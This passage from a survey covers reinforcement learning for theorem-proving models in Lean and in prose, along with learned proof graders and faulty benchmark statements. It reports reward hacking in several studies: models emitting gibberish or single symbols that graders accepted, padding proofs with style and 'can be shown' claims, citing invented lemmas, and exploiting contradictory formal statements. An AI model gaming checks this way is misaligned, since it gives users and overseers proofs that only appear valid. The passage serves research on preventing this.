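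The team therefore has the model attempt each statement eight times before training and keeps the statements it solves one to four times. During training, the program also drops any group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. The trial is a rough filter, since a statement with s = 0.05 still has a 34% chance of passing.

The filter leaves fewer training statements for stronger provers. It kept 3,800 for a model based on Kimina-Prover and 1,700 for one based on the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the Kimina-based model's MiniF2F score from 63.1% to 65.5% with 32 attempts per problem, but the DeepSeek-based model stayed at 75.6%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the shortage of suitable statements and partly to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's earlier training.

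### Credit for individual tactics

GRPO gives every token in a failed proof the same penalty, even if the proof contains nine good tactics and one bad one. Lean's error messages show where the first mistake occurred. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this information to give credit to individual tactics.

Their method gives each tactic in an accepted proof a reward of 1. In a rejected proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the erroneous tactic and each one after it get −0.1. Later tactics count as wrong because the model wrote them as the continuation of an invalid proof. The program subtracts the group's average proof reward from each tactic reward and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. This token usually names the tactic, such as `apply` or `exact`, and so determines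 much of what follows.

In the group with two successes out of eight, the first token of each tactic in a successful proof gets 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48. In a failed attempt at the theorem `q ∧ p` that starts correctly with `apply And.intro` and then wrongly uses `exact hp`, the first token of the correct tactic gets −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88, and the first token of the wrong one gets −0.93. The correct tactic is therefore penalized almost as much as the mistake. But if the successful attempts also began with `apply And.intro`, their credit nearly cancels the penalties, and the update mainly affects the later choices.

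The formula also gives a signal when every attempt fails, because the tactic rewards of −0.05 and −0.1 remain even though the ordinary advantages are zero. These rewards make everything the model tried less likely, especially the erroneous tactics, but they do not indicate what would have worked.

Kim and Yun tested the method on STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover. With 64 attempts per problem, its MiniF2F score rose by 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for plain GRPO. The difference is about three of the 244 test problems. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the score at 64 attempts did not improve. The table shows how STP-Lean scored on MiniF2F when Kim and Yun changed one part of the method at a time.

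| Version of the method | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| Later tactics not counted as wrong after an error | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| Group average not subtracted | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| Same penalty for sound and erroneous tactics | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Credit on the last token only | 56.7% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations run from 0.2 to 0.9 points, so several of these differences could be noise. The main idea, distinguishing sound tactics from erroneous ones, made the score slightly worse at 32 attempts and slightly better at 64. Ji and colleagues also tried rewards based on Lean's detailed feedback and found no benefit. So far, tactic-level credit looks like a modest improvement at best.

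### Revising after an error

Lean's messages have been more useful as text for the model to read. Goedel-Prover-V2 can revise a rejected proof using the errors Lean reports. According to scores collected in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, this raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on MiniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4% at 32 attempts. On PutnamBench, a much harder set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition, the score rose from 6.7% to 8.6%.

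Ji and colleagues trained a model to submit a proof to Lean, read the result and write a new version. They collected failed proofs, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct them using Lean's messages, and kept the corrections that Lean accepted. They first trained the model on about 7,000 examples, including some proofs that were right the first time, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when Lean accepted a proof. The training objective excludes the text of Lean's messages, since the model didn't write it and doesn't need to imitate it.

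This brought the Kimina-based model to 68.4% on MiniF2F at 32 attempts, compared with 65.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The improvement came from revising, since the model scores 64.7%, no better than with ordinary training, when only the first proof in each attempt is counted. Revising takes extra computing, since 32 attempts with one revision each can produce up to 64 proofs. But the original model reached only 67.2% with 128 separate attempts, which suggests that fixing a failed proof is a better use of computing than starting again. The DeepSeek-based model gained just one point from this training, and further rounds of revision did not help it.

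### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A long proof can fail because of a single bad step, so it helps to divide the theorem into parts that the model can prove separately. A sketch does this in Lean. It contains a finished proof of the theorem that relies on lemmas whose own proofs are missing:

```
lemma two_part (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
lemma three_part (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry

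theorem target (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_part n
  have h3 := three_part n
  omega
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `omega` is a tactic for integer arithmetic. Lean accepts this file with a warning about each `sorry`, which confirms that the two lemmas are enough to prove the theorem. The prover can then work on each lemma separately, and failing to prove one does not invalidate a proof of the other.

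DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made this kind of decomposition central to its training. Ji and colleagues credit the approach with solving complex problems and producing synthetic training data on a large scale. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.6% on MiniF2F at 32 attempts, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Decomposition doesn't explain the whole difference, because the newer model also reasons at length before writing a proof and learned from a larger model. Ji and colleagues tried to get small models to decompose problems through prompting alone, but success rates were consistently low.

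LongCat-Flash-Prover gives a clearer comparison because its developers tested one trained model in three ways. In the table, "tools" means the model can submit drafts to Lean and read the results. The budget is 32 throughout, and each call to Lean counts toward it.

| How LongCat-Flash-Prover works | MiniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 84.4% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Whole proofs with tools | 90.2% | 36.1% | 10.4% |
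| Sketches with tools | 93.9% | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Sketches help most on PutnamBench, which has the hardest problems, and nearly triple the score there. A tree search over sketches, which splits difficult lemmas again, raised the PutnamBench score further, from 31.7% to 41.5% with a budget of 118.

### When training itself becomes unstable

Reinforcement learning on long proofs can break down partway through training, with performance collapsing as the updates become erratic. Even a prover that trained smoothly can be unstable in a different sense, because its success can depend heavily on a theorem's wording.

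One cause is a stale policy. To save time, some processors generate proofs while others update the model. The model may change several times before a long attempt is ready for training. The update then uses text that the current model might be unlikely to generate.

The other cause is a mismatch between the inference engine, a program that generates text quickly, and the training engine, a separate program that computes updates. Even with identical parameters, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because they do the arithmetic differently. The effect can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model like LongCat-Flash-Prover, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference may change which subnetworks the token goes through.

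The ratio ρ in GRPO combines both effects:

ρ = (p_train,old / p_infer,old) × (p_train,new / p_train,old).

The subscripts give the engine and the version of the model. The first factor measures the mismatch between the engines and would be 1 if they agreed. The second measures how much the model has changed since it wrote the attempt. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training engine gives it 0.013, ρ is already 1.3 before the model changes.

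The LongCat team handles the mismatch by masking, or leaving out, the text it affects most. For each attempt, the program computes the geometric mean of the first factor over all tokens and discards the whole attempt if the result is too far from 1. A plain product would be useless because a 0.1% discrepancy in the same direction on each of 10,000 tokens multiplies to a factor of about 22,000. The program then removes individual tokens with a large mismatch from the remaining attempts. Finally, clipping limits the effect of staleness.

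Ordinary clipping, however, puts no upper limit on the ratio for failed attempts, because the minimum in the GRPO formula selects the more negative of its two terms. A token with an advantage of −0.58 and a ratio of 10 therefore contributes −5.8. The team adds an upper limit for failed attempts as well.

These measures make sense given the causes, but none of the paper's main experiments trains the model without the mask, so we don't know how much the mask helps. The same training run also went wrong for an unrelated reason: the model found a way to cheat the checker.

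### Comparing scores

Published scores for trained provers are meaningful only alongside the budgets used to obtain them. The PutnamBench results below come from *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, which takes the results for other systems from their developers.

| Prover | Budget per problem | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | 32 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | 1,024 | 7.1% |
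| Goedel-Prover-V2 with revision | 32 | 8.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with revision | 184 | 13.0% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, sketches with tools | 32 | 28.9% |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, with tree search | 118 | 41.5% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | unknown | 87.9% |

At a budget of 32, LongCat-Flash-Prover is clearly ahead of the two older provers, though its developers replaced some benchmark statements they considered faulty with their own versions, which may have helped it a little. Seed-Prover 1.5 can't be ranked against the others on efficiency, because it may be a much better prover or may have used far more computing. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5's training builds tool use directly into the model, and that it solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

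By 2026, "attempt" no longer had a fixed meaning. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that a single attempt can include 16 revisions of the proof plan in one system and 50 rounds of work with Lean in another. Both scores are reported as pass@1. One successful attempt by the team's own agent ran for 95 hours. The researchers argue for comparing systems by cost instead.

### General models working with Lean

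In the LongCat team's tests, general-purpose models did badly at formal proof. With 32 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro solved 1.2% of PutnamBench and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 5.8%. The team concluded that skill at formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. Later results count strongly against this conclusion, at least for newer models that can use Lean while writing a proof.

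*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with open weights and no extra training for the task. The model edits a Lean file, tests possible steps and reads the results. When a run ends without a proof, a new one starts from the saved file. Eureka proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.17 each, including failed runs. First runs solved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts brought the total to 670. The instructions told the model that every statement was provable, which someone working on an open problem wouldn't know. By mid-November 2026, several other systems had reportedly solved all 672.

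These scores leave little room to measure progress on PutnamBench. They could also hide a sensitivity to wording, because an agent that finds one version of a theorem harder may still prove it after more work. Comparing the cost of the proofs might reveal that difference. Eureka's most expensive 1% of solved PutnamBench problems cost at least 18 times as much as the median one.

The harness, the program that connects a model to Lean, greatly affects how many problems the model solves. Moalla and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems in two harnesses, with a budget of $20 per problem in each. The model solved 18 problems in a harness that had it rewrite the entire proof after each round of feedback, and 69 in h1, which lets it make small edits to a saved file and check each one immediately. The model also does better when it starts afresh from time to time. With h1,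 it solved 50 problems when it had to summarize its progress and begin a new context after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200.

More elaborate designs help less than they once did. Goedel-Architect plans a network of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the main model and proofs in ordinary language as a guide, it solved 597 PutnamBench problems with four attempts at each, at $1.47 per problem. The simple h1 loop solved 598 using the same model, with one long attempt at each, at about $1.08 per problem. We can't tell how much seeing the problems during training helped any of these models, but a similar loop solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released before the contest.

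Specialized components sometimes still help on open research problems, which are a harder test. Google DeepMind's Erdős agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its general model. In the May 2026 study, Chaudhuri and colleagues found the full agent two to five times cheaper than a simple loop with the same model on two of the harder problems, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple loop with smaller language models solved any of the nine problems that the full agent had resolved. This suggests that the general model contributed most to the agent's results.

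Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 with the same language model on some of these problems. On five of them, a single long attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121, compared with 76% at $317 for DeepMind's full agent. On a sixth, about sums of numbers with restricted digits, all 16 of h1's attempts failed, though the full agent had solved it.

Success on open problems is still rare in large trials. DeepMind's agent resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, and h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 open targets, or 3.4%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records OpenAI's August release of results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, but a success rate cannot be calculated from a list of successes alone.

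The DeepMind team also examined the best unfinished proofs from a sample of its agent's failures. The agent often wrote a convincing sketch in which one missing lemma was the original problem in slightly different form, even when instructed not to. Other sketches depended on lemmas that the agent described as known results but had invented. Lean accepts both kinds of sketch, so a sketch that compiles may be no closer to a proof than the original statement.

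## Training models to write proofs in ordinary language

A model that writes proofs in ordinary prose cannot get its reward from Lean. The reward can instead come from checking only the final answer, or from another language model trained to grade proofs. A model trained on a grader's scores can learn to write whatever the grader accepts, including bad proofs.

### Reward for the final answer

The simplest reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. One attempt proves that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² and answers 10,000. Another only checks that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are all squares, assumes that the pattern continues, and gives the same answer, so both attempts get a reward of 1.

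Training therefore reinforces proofs and correct guesses equally. If two of ten attempts prove the formula, three guess it and five get the answer wrong, GRPO gives each of the five correct attempts an advantage of +1. If the problem instead says "prove that the sum is n²", this reward is useless because the statement already contains the answer.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to produce correct final answers still frequently write invalid proofs. When asked to check proofs, these models also often approve ones with obvious flaws.

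In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number, but the best model on the USAMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25% of the points. That summer, *MathArena* (2025) ranked GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above the top 1% of human participants in the contests it covered, yet models scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

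### Checking answers by rule and by model

Even matching final answers reliably is difficult. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder set of problems. A rule may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. During training, each of these errors penalizes a correct attempt.

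Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a small language model to review every answer that rule-based checks had rejected. The trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when training used only the rule-based checks.

The team then fine-tuned the small grader to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and it was also right more often when it accepted an answer. But it failed as a source of reward. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators, grade responses to 1,000 training problems. The training reward tracked GPT-4o's scores for about 450 iterations, then shot up. GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single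 symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted as correct. Even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6% accuracy on the benchmarks.

The researchers then wrote 13 types of fake answer and tried them on a range of graders. The fine-tuned grader accepted a bare claim of correctness 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning. The original grader also accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, but the model in training had never found this weakness. A training run that looks healthy is therefore weak evidence that a grader is sound, since a more capable model might find a flaw that the first one missed. Larger graders were generally harder to fool, although one 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still accepted 12% of the fakes.

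A grader called xVerify resisted fake answers much better. It gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, and when Huang and colleagues trained with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that a grader's written reasoning gives a fake answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. xVerify's training data might also explain the result, but its size does not, since a version with half a billion parameters resisted the fakes too. xVerify only has to compare a short answer with a known one, whereas a proof grader has to follow an argument, and the main proof graders so far all write out an analysis before giving a score.

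### Training a proof grader on experts' scores

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an openly released model that both writes and grades proofs. The team first had an earlier model attempt 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

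The team then trained a grader by reinforcement learning. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the grader's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its response has the required format. Giving 1 to a proof that the experts scored 0.5 earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof fails because it divides by zero, a grader that gives it 0 but reports an error in a valid induction step still gets full reward. A writer that relied on this criticism would repair the wrong part. To close the loophole, experts also scored a set of the grader's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so reporting a nonexistent fault can reduce the reward to zero.

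The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. Because the grader was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, 0.96 may be too high.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a 35-billion-parameter grader. A larger model reviews each of the grader's responses and awards 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for a verdict in the wrong direction. This safeguard is weaker because a grader that reaches the right verdict for poor reasons still earns half the reward.

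### Rewarding truthful self-assessment

A writer that can find its own mistakes can fix them before submitting. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof writer to assess its own work, though, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by a self-assessment, with the reward

0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

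Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the quality of the written self-assessment. The table shows the most the writer can earn in each case, which requires m to be 1.

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

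A model that writes a badly flawed proof receives some reward for reporting the flaws, but none for claiming that the proof is correct. It receives more for repairing the proof, so it still has an incentive to solve the problem.

But the formula rewards the writer for agreeing with the grader, even when the grader is wrong. If the grader misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, a writer that points out the flaw and scores itself 0.5 loses at least 0.12. Training can therefore teach the writer to miss the same flaws as the grader.

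### Labeling harder proofs

As the writer improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the grader needs new examples to learn from. Experts take longer to label these examples as the problems get harder. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by having the grader analyze each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and a majority of those checks must confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If the checks confirm no faults, the label is 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in the team's quality checks.

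Running the grader repeatedly helps with flaws that it catches only occasionally. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time, the chance that it misses the flaw in all 64 analyses is about 0.1%. This assumes that the analyses are independent, which they may not be, because they all come from the same model. If the grader never detects a certain kind of flaw, the procedure will label otherwise correct proofs that contain it as perfect, and the next grader will train on those labels.

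For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the same repeated grading to guide a search. It writes 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the analyses from grading, preferably critical ones, and writes a revision for each pair. The cycle stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Experts then judged the top-scoring proofs and found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The Putnam problems had been public for nearly a year when the paper came out, so solutions may have been in the model's training data. This is less likely for the IMO problems.

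### How MiniMax's first grader failed

The Chinese company MiniMax also trains its models with a learned proof grader. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt with the company's M2 model, in which a single language model scored each proof against a marking scheme. The training scores looked good for several hundred steps, but much of what the model learned was style.

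The average proof grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. Most proofs came to follow a template of numbered steps and a "Verification" section, even on problems where this made no mathematical sense. The share of proofs that began with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%. The model often wrote that something "can be shown" in place of the hard part of the argument. The grader seldom penalized this, because the surrounding text was correct and contained the terms in the marking scheme.

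MiniMax's blog post on the same project, *MaxProof*, compares these scores with an independent grader's. The share of solutions with a high training score and a low independent score rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Solutions with perfect training scores were much less reliable. A separate model regraded 30 of them and rated 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect.

The regrading was itself unreliable, as one example in the paper shows. In this problem from the 2010 IMO, six boxes in a row hold one coin each. One kind of move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next box, and the other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The question is whether the last box can end up with exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins and the others with none. M2 answered yes, mainly because it had found nothing to rule this out. The regrading model rightly objected that this is no proof,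 but it also wrongly declared that the answer is no, claiming that both moves preserve a certain weighted sum of the coins modulo 2011.

M2 correctly answered yes, but its argument was bad. The claimed invariant gives the boxes weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, but taking a coin from the first box while adding two to the second raises the weighted sum by 3. The judge rejected the proof partly for a fault that wasn't there, so the 17% figure is a rough estimate. The growing length and uniformity of the proofs are still good evidence that training was rewarding appearance.

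### A stricter grader

For its next model, M3, MiniMax aimed above all to stop the grader from accepting bad proofs, even if that meant rejecting more good ones. Rejecting a good proof usually loses one training example, while accepting a bad one trains the model to write more like it.

The new process has four stages:

1. A program gives zero to empty, repetitive or excessively long responses.
2. A language model removes stock openings, step headings and verification sections, so that style has less influence on the score.
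3. Three judges score what remains. Two use a marking scheme, and one looks for errors without it.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Suppose three judges grade each proof and the lowest score counts. Each judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three then accept a bad proof only 0.1% of the time, but at least one rejects a good proof 27% of the time. Real judges probably share some weaknesses, so the protection against bad proofs will be smaller.

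Noise in the scores is another problem because MiniMax's training method, like GRPO, divides differences in reward by their standard deviation. If half the proofs in a group score 5.0 out of 7 and the other half 5.1, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 7. A trivial disagreement between judges would have as much influence on training as the difference between a worthless proof and a perfect one. MiniMax therefore discards groups whose scores are too close together.

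MiniMax also uses the graded proofs to train two other skills. One copy of the model learns to find faults, with 70% of its reward for describing the same errors as the strict grader and 30% for reaching the same verdict. Another learns to repair proofs from examples of repairs that passed the grader. According to the paper, only repairs with no remaining errors qualified, but according to the company's post, repairs with minor gaps did too. MiniMax then merges all three skills into one model.

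### Evolutionary search with MaxProof

MaxProof is the search procedure that M3 uses on hard problems. M3 first writes a population of 32 proofs and grades each four times, keeping the lowest score. In each round, it chooses four high-scoring proofs that differ from one another and writes two new versions of each, one to fix the reported errors and one to try a different approach. M3 also reads short summaries of the other proofs so it can avoid approaches that have already failed.

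The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs have perfect scores, since a single perfect score could be a grading error. The top four proofs then enter a knockout tournament. In each match, the model votes three times on which proof is more correct. A full search produces 112 proofs and 448 grades in total.

MiniMax reports that some of the largest gains came from instructing the grader to separate what a proof contains from what the grader has worked out for itself. Otherwise, the grader may fill in a missing step and give the writer credit for it.

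The table shows M3's scores out of 42 for the two contests that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Contest | One attempt per problem | Best of the 32 starting proofs | Best proof found by the search | Proof submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

Both final scores would earn a human contestant a gold medal, though the IMO score of 35 only just meets the cutoff. The source of the improvement is less clear. On the USAMO, the best starting proofs already totaled 36 points, so later rounds did not raise the submitted total. Refinement seems to have mattered more on the IMO, where it raised the best total from 24 to 35. But the starting total of 24 came from the best of 32 attempts, and it should not be lower than the 27 points reported for a typical single attempt. The two figures may come from different grading or an unusually lucky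 attempt.

The search also lost points in its final step, the tournament. For the second USAMO problem, the search found a proof worth six points out of seven, but the tournament selected a two-point proof because of its style. None of the proofs for the hardest IMO problem earned any points. Expert reviewers confirmed that every submitted proof with a perfect score was complete and correct.

The strict grader seems to have affected M3's style. The reviewers found that even on fairly routine problems, the model relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed shorter arguments that would explain why the result holds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors the proofs that are easiest to defend.

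### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO before either of these open accounts appeared. Each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and scored 35 points. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that OpenAI's model worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher.

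In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's researchers said they used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to verify, let the model reason for hours, and ran computation in parallel. They avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. On the sixth IMO problem, the model responded that it had no answer, which the team took as an encouraging sign of honesty. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said they probably could not go into much detail about the techniques. The Decoder reports criticism that OpenAI had also not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs.

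Google said slightly more about its preparation. In its announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it said it had given the model a curated collection of good solutions and included some general hints in the model's instructions.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published how it calculated the reward for a proof, what part human scores or learned graders played, or how it prevented reward hacking. The DeepSeek and MiniMax papers show that training with learned graders can produce a gold-medal system, but they are not evidence that either company used this method.

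### People as graders

Human grading is the usual test of whether training with a learned grader has made a model's proofs rigorous, though the procedures vary. OpenAI hired three former IMO medalists to mark each of its 2025 proofs, and all three agreed on the marks. The contest's own graders marked Google's proofs and found most of them easy to follow, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

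Some of the marking that year was informal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives at the closing party asking coordinators to mark solutions on their laptops. When coordinators mark students' scripts, they follow confidential marking schemes and several of them discuss the scripts, partly to keep scores consistent. The informal marking is probably good enough to recognize a complete proof, but less reliable for deciding how many points a partial one deserves.

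By the 2026 IMO, complete solutions were no longer unusual. The Chinese company RedNote reported a perfect score of 42 for its model dots-note-3.0 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Cline, a company that makes coding tools, compared eight models on the same problems in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* and gave GPT-5.6 Sol 42 points and Claude Fable 5 41. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the proofs without being told which model had written each one. Their scores may still favor certain styles of proof, so a one-point difference means little. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more secure than the others because the model has also solved all six problems in Lean.

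Research problems are harder to grade. First Proof, a test held in June 2026, gave AI systems ten unseen problems from mathematicians' research. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six. The organizers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard checking the answers, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Ordinary peer review of a proof typically takes six months or more.

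The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which is the standard that journals use when they ask for minor revisions. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the final scores remained slightly uncertain. A grader trained on such verdicts would inherit that uncertainty, and each new label would cost far more than one for a contest problem.

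## When the reward accepts a proof it should not

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the check without doing the intended task. A model that writes ordinary prose can do this by fooling a learned grader. Lean is much harder to fool, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the verifier in mathematics and code as exact. This is nearly true of Lean's kernel, but a prover's reward depends on more than the kernel. If the formal statement does not mean what its author intended, a valid proof earns reward for the wrong theorem. The software that collects the model's output, runs Lean and reports a verdict may also accept a proof that the kernel never checked or that proves an altered statement.

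### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for wrong statements in five collections of Lean problems: MiniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran checking programs on 13 published versions, containing about 10,300 statements. Each program looks for something that often goes wrong, such as a division, and tries to prove the condition that makes it safe, here that the divisor is not zero. It reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails.

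The programs produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a certificate that a machine can check, such as specific numbers for which a supposed theorem is false.

The 4,833 findings in 10,300 statements do not imply that 47% of the statements are faulty. The 13 versions overlap heavily, and two of them contain the same statements divided differently into practice and test problems. One statement can also produce several findings, and some findings are false alarms. The team checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were harmless. The programs also miss any statement that is sensible in itself but differs in meaning from the original problem, because they never see that problem.

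The certified cases are more reliable but very uneven. Half of the 398 appear to be the 199 extra axioms in ProverBench's files. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can just cite it.

### Missing and contradictory assumptions

Omitting an assumption makes a theorem claim more, which can make it false. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, contestants had to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early version in CombiBench omitted the condition that the points are distinct. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so no prover could have proved the statement.

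A formal statement that omits part of a theorem's conclusion is weaker than the theorem. One textbook exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The formal version didn't require p to be a prime divisor, so a prover could choose p = 1 and use the subgroup that contains only the identity element, which takes almost no work. Similarly, a MiniF2F version of an olympiad inequality left out the question of when the two sides are equal.

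Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions typically make a problem easier, but this is only true of omissions from the conclusion. Deciding whether an omission matters can also take mathematical knowledge, and they seem to misjudge one of their own examples, a ProofNet exercise about linear maps. The textbook assumes that a certain vector space is finite-dimensional, and the formal version does not. They call this assumption essential, but the result holds without it, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, guarantees the subspace that the proof needs.

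If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so a prover can prove the theorem by showing only that the assumptions can't all hold. One formal statement assumed that a list of numbers was strictly increasing and that its last entry equaled its first.

A subtler case in CombiBench concerned an infinite repeating word. The statement was meant to say that N is the smallest period, so it assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged. This made the assumption impossible to satisfy, and a model used the contradiction to prove the theorem without using any facts about repeating words. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. A later version of CombiBench corrects the statement.

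### How one word can change the truth

Lean gives most operations a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does taking the square root of a negative real number. The natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction there stops at zero, and 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions are consistent, but they can change what a familiar formula means.

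The two statements below differ in one word.

```
theorem restore (a b : Int) : a - b + b = a
theorem restore (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
```

The first statement is true for integers, but the second is false because it uses natural numbers. If a is 2 and b is 3, then a − b is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. The same change of type can also make a false statement true. The claim 0 ≤ a − b fails for some integers but holds for all natural numbers, since no natural number is below zero.

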